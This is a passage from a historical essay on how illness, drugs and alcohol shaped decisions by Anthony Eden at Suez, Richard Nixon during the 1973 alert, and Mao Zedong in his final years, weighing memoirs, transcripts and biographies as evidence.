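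Link thought that Vice President Marshall would have reached a compromise if Wilson had died or resigned. Edith Wilson, who was in good health, stopped her husband from resigning in January 1920, two months before the Senate fell seven votes short of approving the Treaty of Versailles. If Link was right, her decision may have mattered more to the League than the state of her husband's judgment.

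## Anthony Eden at Suez in 1956 and Richard Nixon in the alert of October 1973

Anthony Eden was 59 when Britain invaded Egypt in November 1956, and Richard Nixon was 60 when American forces went on worldwide alert in October 1973. Their troubles were fever, medicines, alcohol and exhaustion, whose effects can come and go within hours or days. Neither man had suffered a stroke or showed signs of dementia. Woodrow Wilson's stroke did lasting damage, so his biographers have to compare the years before it with the months after. For Eden and Nixon, historians can compare the decisions made on a bad day with what the same man did a week earlier or the next afternoon.

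### Eden's fever and his medicines

In April 1953 Eden, then Winston Churchill's foreign secretary, had an operation to remove his gall bladder. The surgeon damaged the bile duct, the tube that carries bile from the liver to the gut. Eden needed two more operations, the last in Boston, and the repaired duct never drained reliably. Bacteria that multiply in trapped bile can cause sudden high fever, shivering and exhaustion, and Eden had such attacks for years. The injury nearly prevented him from succeeding Churchill, according to *Late Deceiver* in the London Review of Books, and renewed illness ended his premiership after 21 months.

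He also took Drinamyl, a pill that combined an amphetamine with a barbiturate sedative. The Independent reports that David Owen, a former foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, obtained a document in which Eden's physician confirmed the prescription. The prescription does not show how many pills Eden took, or on which days. Eden gave better evidence himself when he resigned in January 1957, telling colleagues that since July he had needed considerably more drugs, and more stimulants to counteract them.

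Eden's worst fever came between the first decision to prepare for war over Suez and the secret agreement that started the war.

- 26 July 1956: Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of Egypt, nationalised the Suez Canal Company, in which Britain and France held most of the shares.
- 27 July: The British cabinet agreed to use force if diplomacy failed. Eden told President Dwight Eisenhower so the same day, and set up a small group of ministers, the Egypt Committee, to manage the crisis.
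- 5 October: Eden's temperature reached 106°F (41°C) while he was visiting his wife in hospital. Doctors kept him there until 8 October.
- 14 October: Two French envoys brought a plan to Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Israel would attack Egypt, and Britain and France would then seize the canal while claiming to separate the two armies.
- 16 October: Eden and his foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, discussed the plan with French leaders in Paris.
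- 22–24 October: British, French and Israeli representatives met in secret at Sèvres, outside Paris, and signed an agreement to carry it out.
- 25 October: The cabinet agreed to intervene if Israel attacked.
- 29–31 October: Israel attacked. Britain and France sent both sides an ultimatum the next day, and on the 31st British aircraft began bombing Egyptian airfields.
- 5 November: British and French paratroops landed in Egypt.
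- 6 November: Troops came ashore from the sea. The pound was falling and Washington refused to support it, and the cabinet agreed to cease fire at midnight.

### Owen's argument, and the people who wanted the same war

Owen argues that ill health significantly affected Eden's judgment during the crisis. The dates fit this argument, as Eden had left hospital six days before he welcomed a scheme that required him to deceive Parliament, the Americans and most of his own diplomats. This seemed out of character for a man who had made his name as a patient negotiator. In 1954, according to Prospect's *The shadows of Suez*, he settled a dispute over Trieste and an oil crisis in Iran, and agreed with Egypt that British troops would leave the canal zone.

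But Eden's excellent diplomacy of 1954 came after the surgeon damaged his bile duct. The chronic illness therefore cannot by itself explain the war of 1956, and Owen's case has to rest on the fever and the drugs. Eden also wanted Nasser gone long before the fever. In March 1956 Anthony Nutting, a junior Foreign Office minister, suggested that Britain might isolate or neutralise Nasser. By Nutting's account, Eden shouted down the telephone, "I want him destroyed, can't you understand?" Nutting resigned over Suez, which gave him a reason to remember Eden at his worst. If his account is accurate, though, the outburst came before Egypt nationalised the canal company.

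Some of what looks like illness in Eden may have been temperament. Sidney Aster's 1976 biography, as Cook (2021) summarises it, mentions Eden's temper, vanity and indecision, and connects his manner with his violent father and his experience of war. On the night before he resigned in 1955, Churchill told his secretary that he did not believe "Anthony can do it". But he said this two years after Eden's botched operation, so it is limited evidence of what Eden was like when healthy.

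The views of Eden's healthy colleagues are stronger evidence against Owen's argument. The cabinet accepted the use of force ten weeks before the fever. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, was one of the chief hawks on the Egypt Committee, according to The Conversation's *60 years after Suez*. He also shared the mistaken belief that the United States would tolerate the operation, which did more than any other mistake to ruin it. He saw Eisenhower in Washington in late September and came home confident that the president would not obstruct it. Walter Monckton, the minister of defence, had misgivings and gave up that post in October, but he stayed in the cabinet.

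Accounts differ on how much the rest of the cabinet knew. The Conversation's article concludes that Eden largely cut the full cabinet out. The thesis *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis* finds that many of his senior colleagues joined in the collusion, and that Conservative MPs would have supported the policy however the government had reached it. Both can be true if a few senior ministers understood the arrangement with Israel while the others approved an intervention on a partial account of it. Secrecy kept out people who might have objected, but the plan could not work without it, so Eden's concealment is poor evidence of a disordered mind. In January 1958 a writer in The Spectator was already calling it "unfair and ridiculous" to put all the blame on Eden's illness, because ministers had been collectively responsible.

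The French government wanted the war at least as much as Eden did. It was fighting a rebellion in Algeria and believed that Nasser was helping the rebels. French and Israeli ministers met near Paris on 30 September to discuss a joint attack, five days before Eden's fever began. His health can't explain their plan, but it could have affected his answer to it. His answer mattered because Israel wanted British bombers to destroy the Egyptian air force before it could attack Israeli cities. If Eden had refused on 14 October, France and Israel would have had to attack without those bombers or abandon the plan.

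Some historians deny that Eden's judgment lapsed. According to the London Review of Books' *Anthony Eden*, Robert Rhodes James, one of his biographers, thought his Suez policy entirely justified. Lexden (2016), a Conservative peer and historian, argues that Eden had little choice but to act. Among the critics, Carlton, in *Leadership and Change*, endorses a judgment from *The Times* that Eden was the last prime minister to believe Britain was a great power. That belief was common in 1956, so illness is not needed to explain why Eden held it. Hardy (2016), in *No 10's casualties of war*, compares Eden with Tony Blair, who took Britain into Iraq in 2003. The comparison poses a problem for medical explanations, because Hardy considers Blair's choice equally disastrous, and Blair had neither Eden's fevers nor his medication.

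Eden's later behaviour also lends little support to Owen's argument. He flew to Jamaica on 23 November and spent about three weeks there recovering. He was still not candid after this rest, telling the House of Commons on 20 December that there had been no foreknowledge of the Israeli attack. Hennessy (1996) recounts that the journalist Henry Brandon met Eden twenty years later and found him still pleading for "justice before history". Pride could explain this as well as conviction, but Eden never disowned the decision by blaming it on his illness.

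Illness may have made Eden quicker to accept the French plan and less patient with anyone who might have found flaws in it. A rested prime minister might have asked what Eisenhower would do when he learned of it. Illness is much less likely to have given Eden the aim of overthrowing Nasser, since he held that aim before the fever and shared it with Macmillan and the French.

### Nixon in the first week of the October war

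Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Nixon was already trying to keep his office amid Watergate, the scandal that began when men working for his re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters. On 10 October his vice president, Spiro Agnew, resigned after a corruption case. Henry Kissinger, both secretary of state and national security adviser, handled most of the diplomacy. He had his telephone calls transcribed, and historians can use the transcripts to follow the president's condition almost by the hour.

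Just before 8 p.m. on 11 October, the office of the British prime minister, Edward Heath, asked to speak to Nixon. According to CBS News, Kissinger asked his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, "Can we tell them no? When I talked to the president, he was loaded." Scowcroft suggested saying that Nixon was unavailable and offering Kissinger instead, and Kissinger said the president could talk in the morning. Haaretz's *When a Loaded Nixon Confused Syria and Egypt During Yom Kippur War* (2019) reports that Nixon had confused Syria with Egypt about half an hour earlier.

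A sober person can mix up two countries, so the slip is weak evidence of drunkenness. Kissinger's remark is stronger evidence, because he made it privately, within the hour, to a colleague who had to act on it. The impairment did almost no harm, since Heath could wait until the next day.

By the next afternoon Nixon was pressing for an airlift to Israel, one of the most important decisions of the war. Israel was losing aircraft and tanks quickly, and Kissinger wanted to resupply it discreetly, with civilian planes, to avoid angering the Arab states, but the airlines refused to fly into a war zone. At 3:25 p.m. on 12 October, less than twenty hours after the Heath call, Nixon spoke to his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, for one minute. No transcript survives, but a Pentagon memorandum written afterwards records that he ordered an airlift to begin. Two days later he told Kissinger that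 the United States would "get blamed just as much for three planes as for 300". The Department of Defense's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, credits Nixon with grasping the problem far better than Kissinger did. Nixon's drunkenness on the evening of the 11th is therefore weak evidence of his ability on the 12th, and anyone who blames alcohol for a decision has to show what condition he was in when he made it.

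Nixon's aides sometimes managed him before he showed any sign of drinking. On the first day of the war, Kissinger urged the White House chief of staff, Alexander Haig, to keep Nixon in Florida to avoid "any hysterical moves" (Burr, 2003, *The October War and U.S. Policy*). Later that month, Nixon instructed Kissinger, who was in Moscow, to work with the Soviet Union to impose a peace settlement. Kissinger was shocked and did not comply.

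### The night of 24–25 October

The superpowers arranged a ceasefire for 22 October, but Israel went on encircling Egypt's Third Army, a force of 20,000 men. Kissinger had helped to bring this about by telling the Israelis, during a stop in Tel Aviv, that they would get no "violent protests from Washington" if something happened in the night while he was flying home. He expected a few more hours of fighting, but it continued for several days.

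Meanwhile Nixon had dismissed Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, after the attorney general and his deputy refused to. Democrats in Congress began to call for impeachment. The Department of Defense history says that Nixon was reportedly drinking heavily in the days that followed. Soon after 7 p.m. on 24 October he telephoned Kissinger, who later recalled that he was "as agitated and emotional as I had ever heard him". Nixon said that his enemies wanted to kill the president and that he might physically die.

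At 9:35 p.m. the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read Kissinger a letter in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together. If the United States refused, Brezhnev warned, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. Kissinger asked Haig whether to wake the president. "No," Haig replied. When they spoke again at 10:20, Kissinger said that Nixon "would just start charging around" before they had analysed the problem. Haig insisted that Nixon had to be part of everything they did, but when Kissinger again offered to wake him, Haig changed the subject to where to meet. Kissinger proposed the State Department. Haig wanted the White House, where the officials would more plausibly seem to be acting under the president's authority.

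Kissinger led the meeting, which began at about 10:40 p.m. in the White House Situation Room. With him were Schlesinger, Haig, Scowcroft, Director of Central Intelligence William Colby, Admiral Thomas Moorer of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a military assistant. None of the seven held elected office. At 11:41 Moorer, at Schlesinger's direction, ordered American forces around the world to DEFCON 3. The DEFCON, or "defense condition", scale runs from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 for nuclear war. The United States had not prepared so visibly for a war with the Soviet Union since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The officials also sent aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division.

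They also wrote to foreign leaders in Nixon's name. The State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* includes a message to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, which they approved and sent at 11:55 p.m. A reply to Brezhnev followed at 5:40 a.m. and warned of "incalculable consequences". Nixon was asleep upstairs. In the morning, Haig told him what had happened, Kissinger briefed him at eight, and he approved all of it.

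The transcripts from 24 October, the evening of the alert, indicate that Nixon was distressed and that his aides believed he would be no use. They do not establish that he was too drunk to take part, because the evidence that he was "loaded" concerns 11 October.

### Who authorised the alert

In a passage from his memoirs that the Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes, Nixon claims that when Haig told him of Brezhnev's message, he asked for a meeting at the White House to plan a firm reaction, "even the shock of a military alert". Schlesinger instead remembered Haig leaving the meeting from time to time and returning to report whether the president had agreed to a proposal. Burr finds that Nixon did not see the message until the next day and took no part in the discussion.

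Haig's insistence on meeting at the White House slightly supports Nixon's version, but Haig did not say that Nixon had asked for it, and he had just advised against waking him. The Department of Defense history gives two possible explanations for Schlesinger's memory. Either Haig left the room as a ruse, to persuade the others that the president was in command, or Schlesinger misremembered and so preserved the fiction of presidential authority. Both Nixon and Schlesinger had reason to prefer a story in which the president had consented. Even if Schlesinger was right, Haig was the only person in the room who had heard from Nixon, and Schlesinger, as defense secretary, raised the readiness of nuclear forces on a staff member's word.

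Schlesinger could make a reasonable case for raising readiness by himself, because an alert is not an order to fight and the defense secretary is directly below the president in the chain of command. The letters are harder to defend. Staff routinely write presidents' letters, but a threat to a nuclear power needs the approval of the person whose name is on it.

The officials had no lawful substitute for Nixon that night. Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve, but no one can use it without a vice president. Agnew had resigned, and Congress had not yet confirmed his successor, Gerald Ford.

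### Whether Nixon would have done better

The officials acting for Nixon were awake, experienced and able to correct one another. When Kissinger suggested telling the Israelis to hit the Third Army if Soviet troops arrived, Moorer pointed out that this would give Moscow an excuse to intervene. Nixon, who had spoken of dying a few hours earlier, would probably not have improved the discussion.

They nevertheless misread the Soviet Union badly. Kissinger thought that Moscow was exploiting Watergate. "They find a cripple facing impeachment," he told Haig, "and why shouldn't they go in there". Schlesinger agreed. But Soviet leaders barely understood Watergate. Brezhnev suspected Kissinger of having tricked him in Tel Aviv, so he added the threat of unilateral action himself, as a bluff. His government had no serious plans to intervene. American officials knew how weak their president was, assumed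 that their opponents knew it too, and raised the alert partly to disprove it.

The evidence available that night made intervention look possible. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and the Soviet airlift to Egypt had stopped, which might have meant that the aircraft were being prepared to carry troops. Quandt (2023), who ran the Middle East office of the National Security Council during the crisis, attended most of the crisis group's meetings. He took the letter for a bluff and later said, as quoted by Burr, "we wanted to teach him a lesson". Kissinger also called the threat a bluff when he met a Chinese envoy the next afternoon, but years later he said he hadn't seen it as one.

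The alert did not stay secret, and it angered every NATO ally except Britain, the only one the Americans had consulted. *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (Dobrynin, 1973) notes that radio stations were reporting the alert before Scowcroft called the Soviet ambassador. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to mobilise in response. Brezhnev refused, guessing that trouble at home had strained Nixon's nerves, and said, "Let him cool down". The gamble succeeded largely because the Soviets chose not to respond to it.

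A healthy Nixon might well have ordered the same alert. In October 1969 he had secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces to frighten Moscow over Vietnam. His approval on the morning of the 25th is also weak evidence for this, since by then he could not have reversed the alert without revealing that he had slept through it. But only days earlier he had wanted to settle the war jointly with the Soviet Union, and he might have read Brezhnev's letter as an offer rather than as the challenge Kissinger saw in it.

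The decision Nixon's advisers made for him was therefore probably better than any he could have made at eleven that night, and not clearly different from the one he would have made when rested. Its weakness was that nobody in the room outranked Kissinger, who held two of the government's main foreign policy posts. Kissinger had given the Israelis a private assurance, unknown to Defense Secretary Schlesinger, that helped to provoke Brezhnev's letter. A president fit to work could have asked Kissinger why the Soviets were so angry.

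### The Schlesinger instruction

Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974. On 22 August the *Washington Post*, as quoted in Pearls and Irritations, reported that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had kept watch to ensure that no orders reached military units outside the normal chain of command. In the famous version of the story, Schlesinger told commanders to check with him before obeying any unusual order from Nixon, especially an order to use nuclear weapons.

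Schlesinger was the source of the story. The Department of Defense's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense* recounts that Ford, by then president, was stunned to learn that his defense secretary had told it to reporters over lunch. Schlesinger stood by it for years. He said he had directed that any White House order arriving "other than through me" should come to him and that no one should act on it. According to Taylor, he said this in July 1974 to General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

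Schlesinger had been worrying for some time. TIME cites a 1983 report by the journalist Seymour Hersh that Joseph Laitin, a former White House press official, went to him in the spring of 1974. Laitin asked whether a president could use nuclear weapons without the defense secretary knowing, and what would happen if Nixon refused to leave office and called for troops to surround Washington.

History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* rejects the whole story, finding no document or official to support Schlesinger. According to the article, Brown asked commanders on 8 August for greater vigilance, and two messages sent the next day under Schlesinger's name expressed little more than loyalty to the new president. General Bruce Palmer, who received them, thought them insulting, and Moorer called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous".

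These objections weaken the larger version of the story more than the smaller one. A private word with Brown would leave no document, and Palmer and Moorer were complaining about the August messages. Moorer had also retired at the start of July, so he was in no position to know what Schlesinger told Brown, his successor. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* reports that Brown told colleagues of a strange conversation with the secretary, which is the closest thing to independent support. Taylor says that Brown later confirmed the instruction, but the words he quotes only explain that troop orders normally pass through a Pentagon command centre. The Pentagon's historians are also inconsistent, since the Department of Defense's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence* treats the instruction as fact.

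Schlesinger probably did say something like this to Brown. It is doubtful that it went any further, and there is no good evidence that field commanders were specially ordered to check with Schlesinger. It changed no decision, because Nixon is not known to have tried to give an improper order in his last weeks in office.

How far Schlesinger overstepped depends on the wording of his instruction. Military orders ordinarily pass through the defense secretary, so telling Brown to watch for orders that bypassed the secretary was partly a reminder of the rules. But a president could order the use of nuclear weapons without the secretary's consent. If Schlesinger meant his instruction to cover them, he was giving himself a veto that no law provided. The story was influential nonetheless. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senior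 officers to consult him before carrying out any order to attack. The Japan Times (2021) reports that, according to a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, Milley knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger".

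## Mao Zedong's last years, 1971–1976

Nobody in China could bypass or remove Mao Zedong, whereas Nixon's advisers could act without him for a night and Congress could eventually have removed him. Mao had led the Communist Party to victory in the civil war in 1949. *Still Pursuing the Historical Mao*, by the political scientist Frederick Teiwes, describes him as having from then on the unchallengeable standing of an emperor who had founded a dynasty. Between 1971 and 1976 he lost the use of his legs, much of his sight and nearly all of his speech, but his colleagues still treated a few words from him as an order.

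### The course of the illness

In September 1971 Lin Biao, Mao's defence minister and chosen successor, fled China after the discovery of a plot against Mao, and died when his aircraft crashed in Mongolia. Mao had expected total loyalty from Lin, and Teiwes writes of Mao's "virtual emotional collapse" afterwards. By early 1972 Mao also had a lung infection and congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body.

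Nixon came to Beijing in February 1972. Mao's interpreter, Tang Wensheng, recalled in remarks quoted by the Nixon Foundation that the chairman had been unconscious nine days before the two men met. The meeting was planned for ten minutes but lasted sixty-five, and Zhou Enlai, the premier, kept checking his watch. As soon as it ended, Mao sank back in his chair with an oxygen mask on. The Chinese told the Americans nothing about his condition. Mao's illness does not explain the opening to the United States. Richard Solomon's White House study, *Copies of My China Analysis for the President and Secretary Kissinger* (1976), dates the first Chinese moves to after the summer of 1970, when Mao was still well.

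By 1974 Mao had trouble walking and swallowing, his speech was slurred, and cataracts had nearly blinded him. That July doctors diagnosed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), according to ChinaFile's *Mao the Man, Mao the God*. A surgeon treated the cataract in his right eye in the summer of 1975, and his physician, Li Zhisui, writes that Mao could then read official documents for himself again. In late October his breathing, heart and kidneys worsened. He had heart attacks in May and June 1976 and a third on 2 September. He died ten minutes after midnight on 9 September, aged 82.

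### What ALS does, and what it usually spares

ALS kills the nerve cells that carry commands from the brain and spinal cord to the muscles, which weaken and waste away. Patients gradually lose the use of their limbs and the ability to speak and swallow, in either order, and finally the ability to breathe. They slur their words because the tongue, lips and throat no longer move properly. A stroke can damage the ability to use language, so that a patient cannot find a word in speech or in writing. Mao often wrote down what he could not pronounce, which is good evidence that he could still use language.

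The disease usually leaves reason intact, but up to half of patients develop some change in thinking or behaviour, mostly mild, and perhaps one in seven develops frontotemporal dementia, which damages judgment and restraint. Mao's weak heart, frequent shortage of oxygen and years of taking barbiturate sleeping pills could also have impaired his thinking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Medical mystery*, by a kidney specialist, concludes that he was "mentally clear to the end". A diagnosis cannot establish that, so the records of his conversations are better evidence.

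The fullest record is the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American account of Mao's meeting with Henry Kissinger on 21 October 1975. Mao stood and spoke with great difficulty. On seeing Kissinger's wife, he sat down, asked for a pad and wrote that she towered over her husband. Kissinger had told Deng Xiaoping, the vice premier, the day before that neither country asked anything of the other. Mao asked why, if that were true, Kissinger had come and why the Chinese would receive him. He brought up a recent book by a *New York Times* military correspondent and a speech by Senator Barry Goldwater, and Kissinger knew of neither. Mao pointed to his head and said that this part was working well.

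Aides could have supplied Mao with the book, the speech and even the retort about Kissinger's visit, but they could hardly have supplied more than an hour of quick replies. The USC US-China Institute's *Analysis of Secretary Kissinger's Meeting with Chairman Mao, October 21, 1975*, an American assessment written after the meeting, credits him with "mental agility" and command of China's general strategy, but judges him "clearly incapable of detailed or sustained work". Mao himself had told his visitors that he ignored routine affairs and read only the international news.

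According to the same assessment, some of his cryptic remarks might have been the wanderings of "a somewhat senile man". When Mao asked whether Kissinger could help to cure his inability to speak clearly, the Americans wondered if he was hinting that China no longer listened to him, but he was probably talking about his throat. Obscurity is weak evidence of dementia in Mao. Teiwes says in *Livläkare Li Zhisuis memoarer* (Bakken 1997), an interview published in Swedish, that other leaders had found him inconsistent and hard to understand since late 1958.

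In the autumn of 1975, Mao could still form and defend an opinion, but he could not study a problem for long, and he knew about most of the country's affairs only through other people.

### How Mao's words reached the Politburo

Zhang Yufeng, a former attendant on Mao's private train, had become his secretary and companion. She could understand his speech when almost nobody else could, and while he was nearly blind he relied on her and other staff to read papers to him. Li complains that she also had power over Mao's treatment. By his account, she thought the doctors useless and objected when they wanted to feed Mao intravenously, and the guard officer responsible for the household would not oppose her.

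Politics also interfered with Mao's care. Wang Dongxing, who commanded Mao's bodyguard, kept the doctors from proposing a second cataract operation in October 1975. According to Li, Wang feared that irritating Mao might hasten Deng's fall.

An interpreter could not simply make up what Mao meant, at least when he was awake and able to follow. *Meeting between Mr. Muldoon and Mao Zedong at Chairman Mao's Residence* (1976), New Zealand's record of his talk with its prime minister, describes the procedure in detail. Mao grunted and groaned. An unnamed woman, whom the note-taker calls his "interpreter/nurse", said in Chinese what she thought he meant and waited for a sign that she was right. If she was wrong, she tried again. When that failed, Mao asked for a pencil and wrote while she steadied the pad. A second interpreter then turned the result into polished English. Tang Wensheng and a colleague,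 Wang Hairong, had done much the same in front of Kissinger, repeating Mao's words back to him before translating them.

Mao had no check on what happened to his words after a meeting. He chaired the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, for the last time on 3 May 1975. The official transcript, *Chairman Mao's Talk with Members of the Politburo who Were in Beijing*, begins with members shaking his hand one by one. Premier Zhou Enlai told Mao he had not seen him for almost a year. Zhou seems to have been exaggerating, since other accounts say he flew to see Mao in Changsha the previous December, but even the premier saw little of him. At the same meeting Mao warned his wife, Jiang Qing, and three allies against acting as a "gang of four". They led the party's radical wing, which had gained power during the Cultural Revolution, the violent campaign Mao began in 1966 against supposed enemies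 of socialism inside the party.

After that, messengers told the Politburo what Mao wanted. Tang and Wang Hairong had often done this work, but in the autumn of 1975 Mao gave it to his nephew Mao Yuanxin, an official from the north-east who sympathised with the radicals. Mao Yuanxin reported to his uncle on events, wrote down his replies and delivered them. Politburo members could discuss an instruction among themselves, but they could seldom ask Mao what he meant. Jiang Qing had limited access to her husband, and Li says she passed messages through the nephew and Zhang Yufeng. Edith Wilson had similarly controlled President Wilson's papers while he was ill, but the Senate could still vote without him.

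### The second fall of Deng Xiaoping

Mao had already purged Deng once, early in the Cultural Revolution, though he protected him from physical harm. He brought Deng back in 1973, when Zhou had cancer, and in 1975 put him in charge of much of the government. Deng began restoring order to the economy and the army. Teiwes finds that Mao strongly supported him until October 1975.

The quarrel grew out of a letter that Liu Bing, an official at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sent to Mao through Deng in August. In it, Liu complained about the two radicals who ran the university. Mao took the letter as an attack on himself and believed that Deng had sided with Liu. That autumn he told his nephew that Deng cared nothing for class struggle and wanted to undo the Cultural Revolution. But he did not dismiss Deng at once. In November he asked him to oversee a party resolution judging the Cultural Revolution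 mostly correct. Deng declined, saying he had been out of politics for most of it.

Zhou died on 8 January 1976. Deng gave the eulogy a week later, and a correspondent quoted in *The Second Rise and Fall of Teng Hsiao-p'ing* (an older spelling of Deng's name) called it "an impressive demonstration that he is now in charge in China". The eulogy was Deng's last official appearance before his fall. At the start of April huge crowds mourned Zhou in Tiananmen Square, and some of them attacked the radicals. Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin took the Politburo's reports on the protest to him and brought back his reply. On 7 April the Politburo dismissed Deng from all his posts but, as Mao wished, let him stay in the party.

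Illness could have affected this decision by limiting what Mao was told. During the Great Leap Forward, his disastrous economic campaign of 1958, he toured the provinces in his special train because he distrusted official reports. By 1975 he could not travel to check anything, and his main informant was a young man who disliked Deng's policies. If Mao had still met Zhou and the other veterans every week, he would at least have heard the case for Deng.

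Even so, the reason for purging Deng was Mao's own. He regarded the Cultural Revolution as one of his great achievements and would let people repair its damage only if they did not call it a mistake. Teiwes points out that he had treated the Great Leap the same way. Mao had also purged Deng in the 1960s, when he was fit enough to swim in the Yangtze, so his conduct in 1976 was consistent with his past behavior. The request for a resolution gave Deng a chance to save himself, which suggests that Mao was testing him rather than being steered by his wife.

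Mao met Kissinger in the same month that he was turning against Deng. Deng attended the meeting, and Mao teased him and quoted him with approval. The Americans concluded that Deng was certainly Zhou's replacement and perhaps Mao's. Either Mao had not yet made up his mind about Deng, or he could still hide what he thought.

In March 1976 Solomon told his superiors that they were "unable to tell how much the Chairman is being used" by Deng's enemies. His best guess was that radicals and disgruntled generals had combined to block Deng, and that Mao had then withdrawn his backing because Deng lacked support in the Politburo. Solomon did not know about Mao's talks with his nephew, which make it more likely that Mao turned against Deng first and the Politburo followed.

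### The choice of Hua Guofeng

Hua Guofeng had made his career in Hunan, Mao's home province, and came to Beijing only in 1971. In February 1976 the party announced that he, not Deng, would be acting premier. On 7 April he became premier and first vice-chairman of the party, directly below Mao. Teiwes calls him a very personal choice that amazed everyone. Marshal Ye Jianying had sat on the Politburo with Hua since 1973, but Teiwes (2024) writes in *Understanding Elite Politics Through Relentless Research* that Ye admitted he could not make out Hua's "political color" until that spring.

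The surprising choice of Hua as premier is evidence that Mao made it himself. The people who controlled access to Mao had no reason to want Hua. Solomon noted that wall posters in 1974 had attacked Hua for suppressing leftists in Hunan. If Jiang Qing or Mao Yuanxin had been inventing Mao's wishes, they would have chosen a premier from their own camp. Hua had both of them arrested less than a month after Mao died. Deng's fall is harder to interpret because it suited Mao Yuanxin, who relayed Mao's instructions, as well as Mao.

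On the evening of 30 April Mao received Robert Muldoon, the prime minister of New Zealand. Muldoon's party had about twenty minutes' notice, and their hosts asked them to shake hands gently. Mao's interpreter almost lifted him to his feet and supported him while he greeted them. Mao then slumped in his armchair "in a state of seeming collapse". The talk lasted about fifteen minutes, and Hua was present.

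Muldoon said that the will of the people would prevail. Mao answered, "No, no," and then, "There is Russia." He knew that New Zealand objected to China's nuclear tests, told Muldoon "You should curse us", and said that the tests would move underground in a few years. He had also invited Kissinger to curse him six months earlier. He asked about Muldoon's talks in Japan and asked the male interpreter which American university he had attended. The remarks suggest that Mao knew whom he was meeting and why, but they were short and familiar, and none required him to weigh anything. Te Ara's *Robert Muldoon with Mao Zedong, Beijing, China, 30 April 1976*, an entry in New Zealand's national encyclopedia, treats the meeting as largely symbolic and says the real negotiations were with Hua.

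After the visitors left, Hua stayed to discuss domestic affairs, and Mao wrote him three notes. In two of them, Mao told him to take his time and to follow past principles. The third, in six Chinese characters, read "With you in charge, I'm at ease". After Mao's death, Hua presented the notes as a testament, and *Mao and Hua* reproduces a 1977 poster with the third as its slogan.

Mao wrote the sentence himself, so no interpreter or messenger could have distorted it, but its meaning is less certain. *With you in charge, I'm at ease* gives the recollection of Zhang Hanzhi, whose husband, the foreign minister Qiao Guanhua, had been at the Muldoon meeting. She said that Hua showed Qiao the three notes that night or soon after, and explained the third, which contained the sentence, as an instruction about the campaign against Deng in Sichuan province. By her account, Mao was trusting Hua with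 one regional problem. Zhang had some reason to play down the note, since Hua's government later dismissed her husband, but her account fits the other two notes, which read like advice on current work.

Hua's claim did not depend on the note, because Mao had made him second in the party three weeks earlier and had said that the public should get to know him. Mao might still have discarded Hua if he had lived another two years. He had already named three other successors, and had turned against Liu Shaoqi, driven Lin Biao to flee and passed over Wang Hongwen.

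### Li Zhisui and the other witnesses

Much of what historians know about Mao's physical health comes from his doctor, Li Zhisui, who published *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* in 1994, after moving to the United States. Jenne (2026), in *Mao's Doctor Knew Too Much*, describes several problems with the book. Li said he burned his diaries during the Cultural Revolution and later rebuilt them from memory. His editor, Anne Thurston, spent two years turning a fragmentary manuscript into a story. The original translator thought the publisher had pressed for more scandalous material, and Li admitted that the Chinese edition had been translated back from English. In his *Introduction to the English Edition* of the official Chinese biography of Mao, Hans van de Ven says instead that Li took his diary abroad, but if so, somebody should have been able to produce it.

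Three members of Mao's staff disputed Li's memoir in a signed rebuttal carried by Chinese state media. They said, among other things, that Li became Mao's doctor in 1957, not 1954. That dispute concerns the early chapters. Li's place on the medical team in Mao's last years is not in serious doubt, and visitors saw many of the symptoms he describes.

Teiwes told Bakken that Li was excellent on life in the household, but that he was a hostile witness who exaggerated his closeness to Mao and often relied on gossip. Li's chapter on Deng's fall shows the weakness of his account of politics. He admits that he rarely saw Mao in the autumn of 1975 and that not even Wang Dongxing knew what Mao was thinking. Yet he gives a detailed list of Mao's complaints about Deng, from talks that he says were secret. He probably took it from a compilation of those talks that the party circulated to officials in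 March 1976. The compilation is the fullest statement of Mao's motives, and it was prepared by Mao Yuanxin, who carried Mao's messages. The only evidence that Mao approved the text is the party's statement that he had checked it.

Pang Xianzhi and Jin Chongji wrote the official biography using the party's central archive, which is closed to foreign and most Chinese scholars. But they had to produce an account that the Central Committee could endorse, in line with its 1981 verdict on Mao. Van de Ven still finds the biography valuable. Its last chapters show Mao unsure how to proceed, turning to the radicals or to Zhou as his mood changed. Cognitive decline might explain this wavering, but a healthy man who wanted both a permanent revolution and a working economy might also have wavered, and Mao had swung between the two for most of his time in power.

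### The CIA's estimates

For years the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) underrated Mao because it believed he was sick. *The CIA's Analysis into Mao Zedong's Health, Succession, and the Cultural Revolution* (Miller, 2024) reviews the declassified reports. The agency had called Mao dead more than twenty times since the mid-1950s. A 1962 study concluded that a serious medical disorder was wearing him down and predicted that he would retire, die or lose his post, although it described its own medical evidence as "not impressive". It also treated his swimming as a sign of poor health, because stroke patients swim to rebuild their strength.

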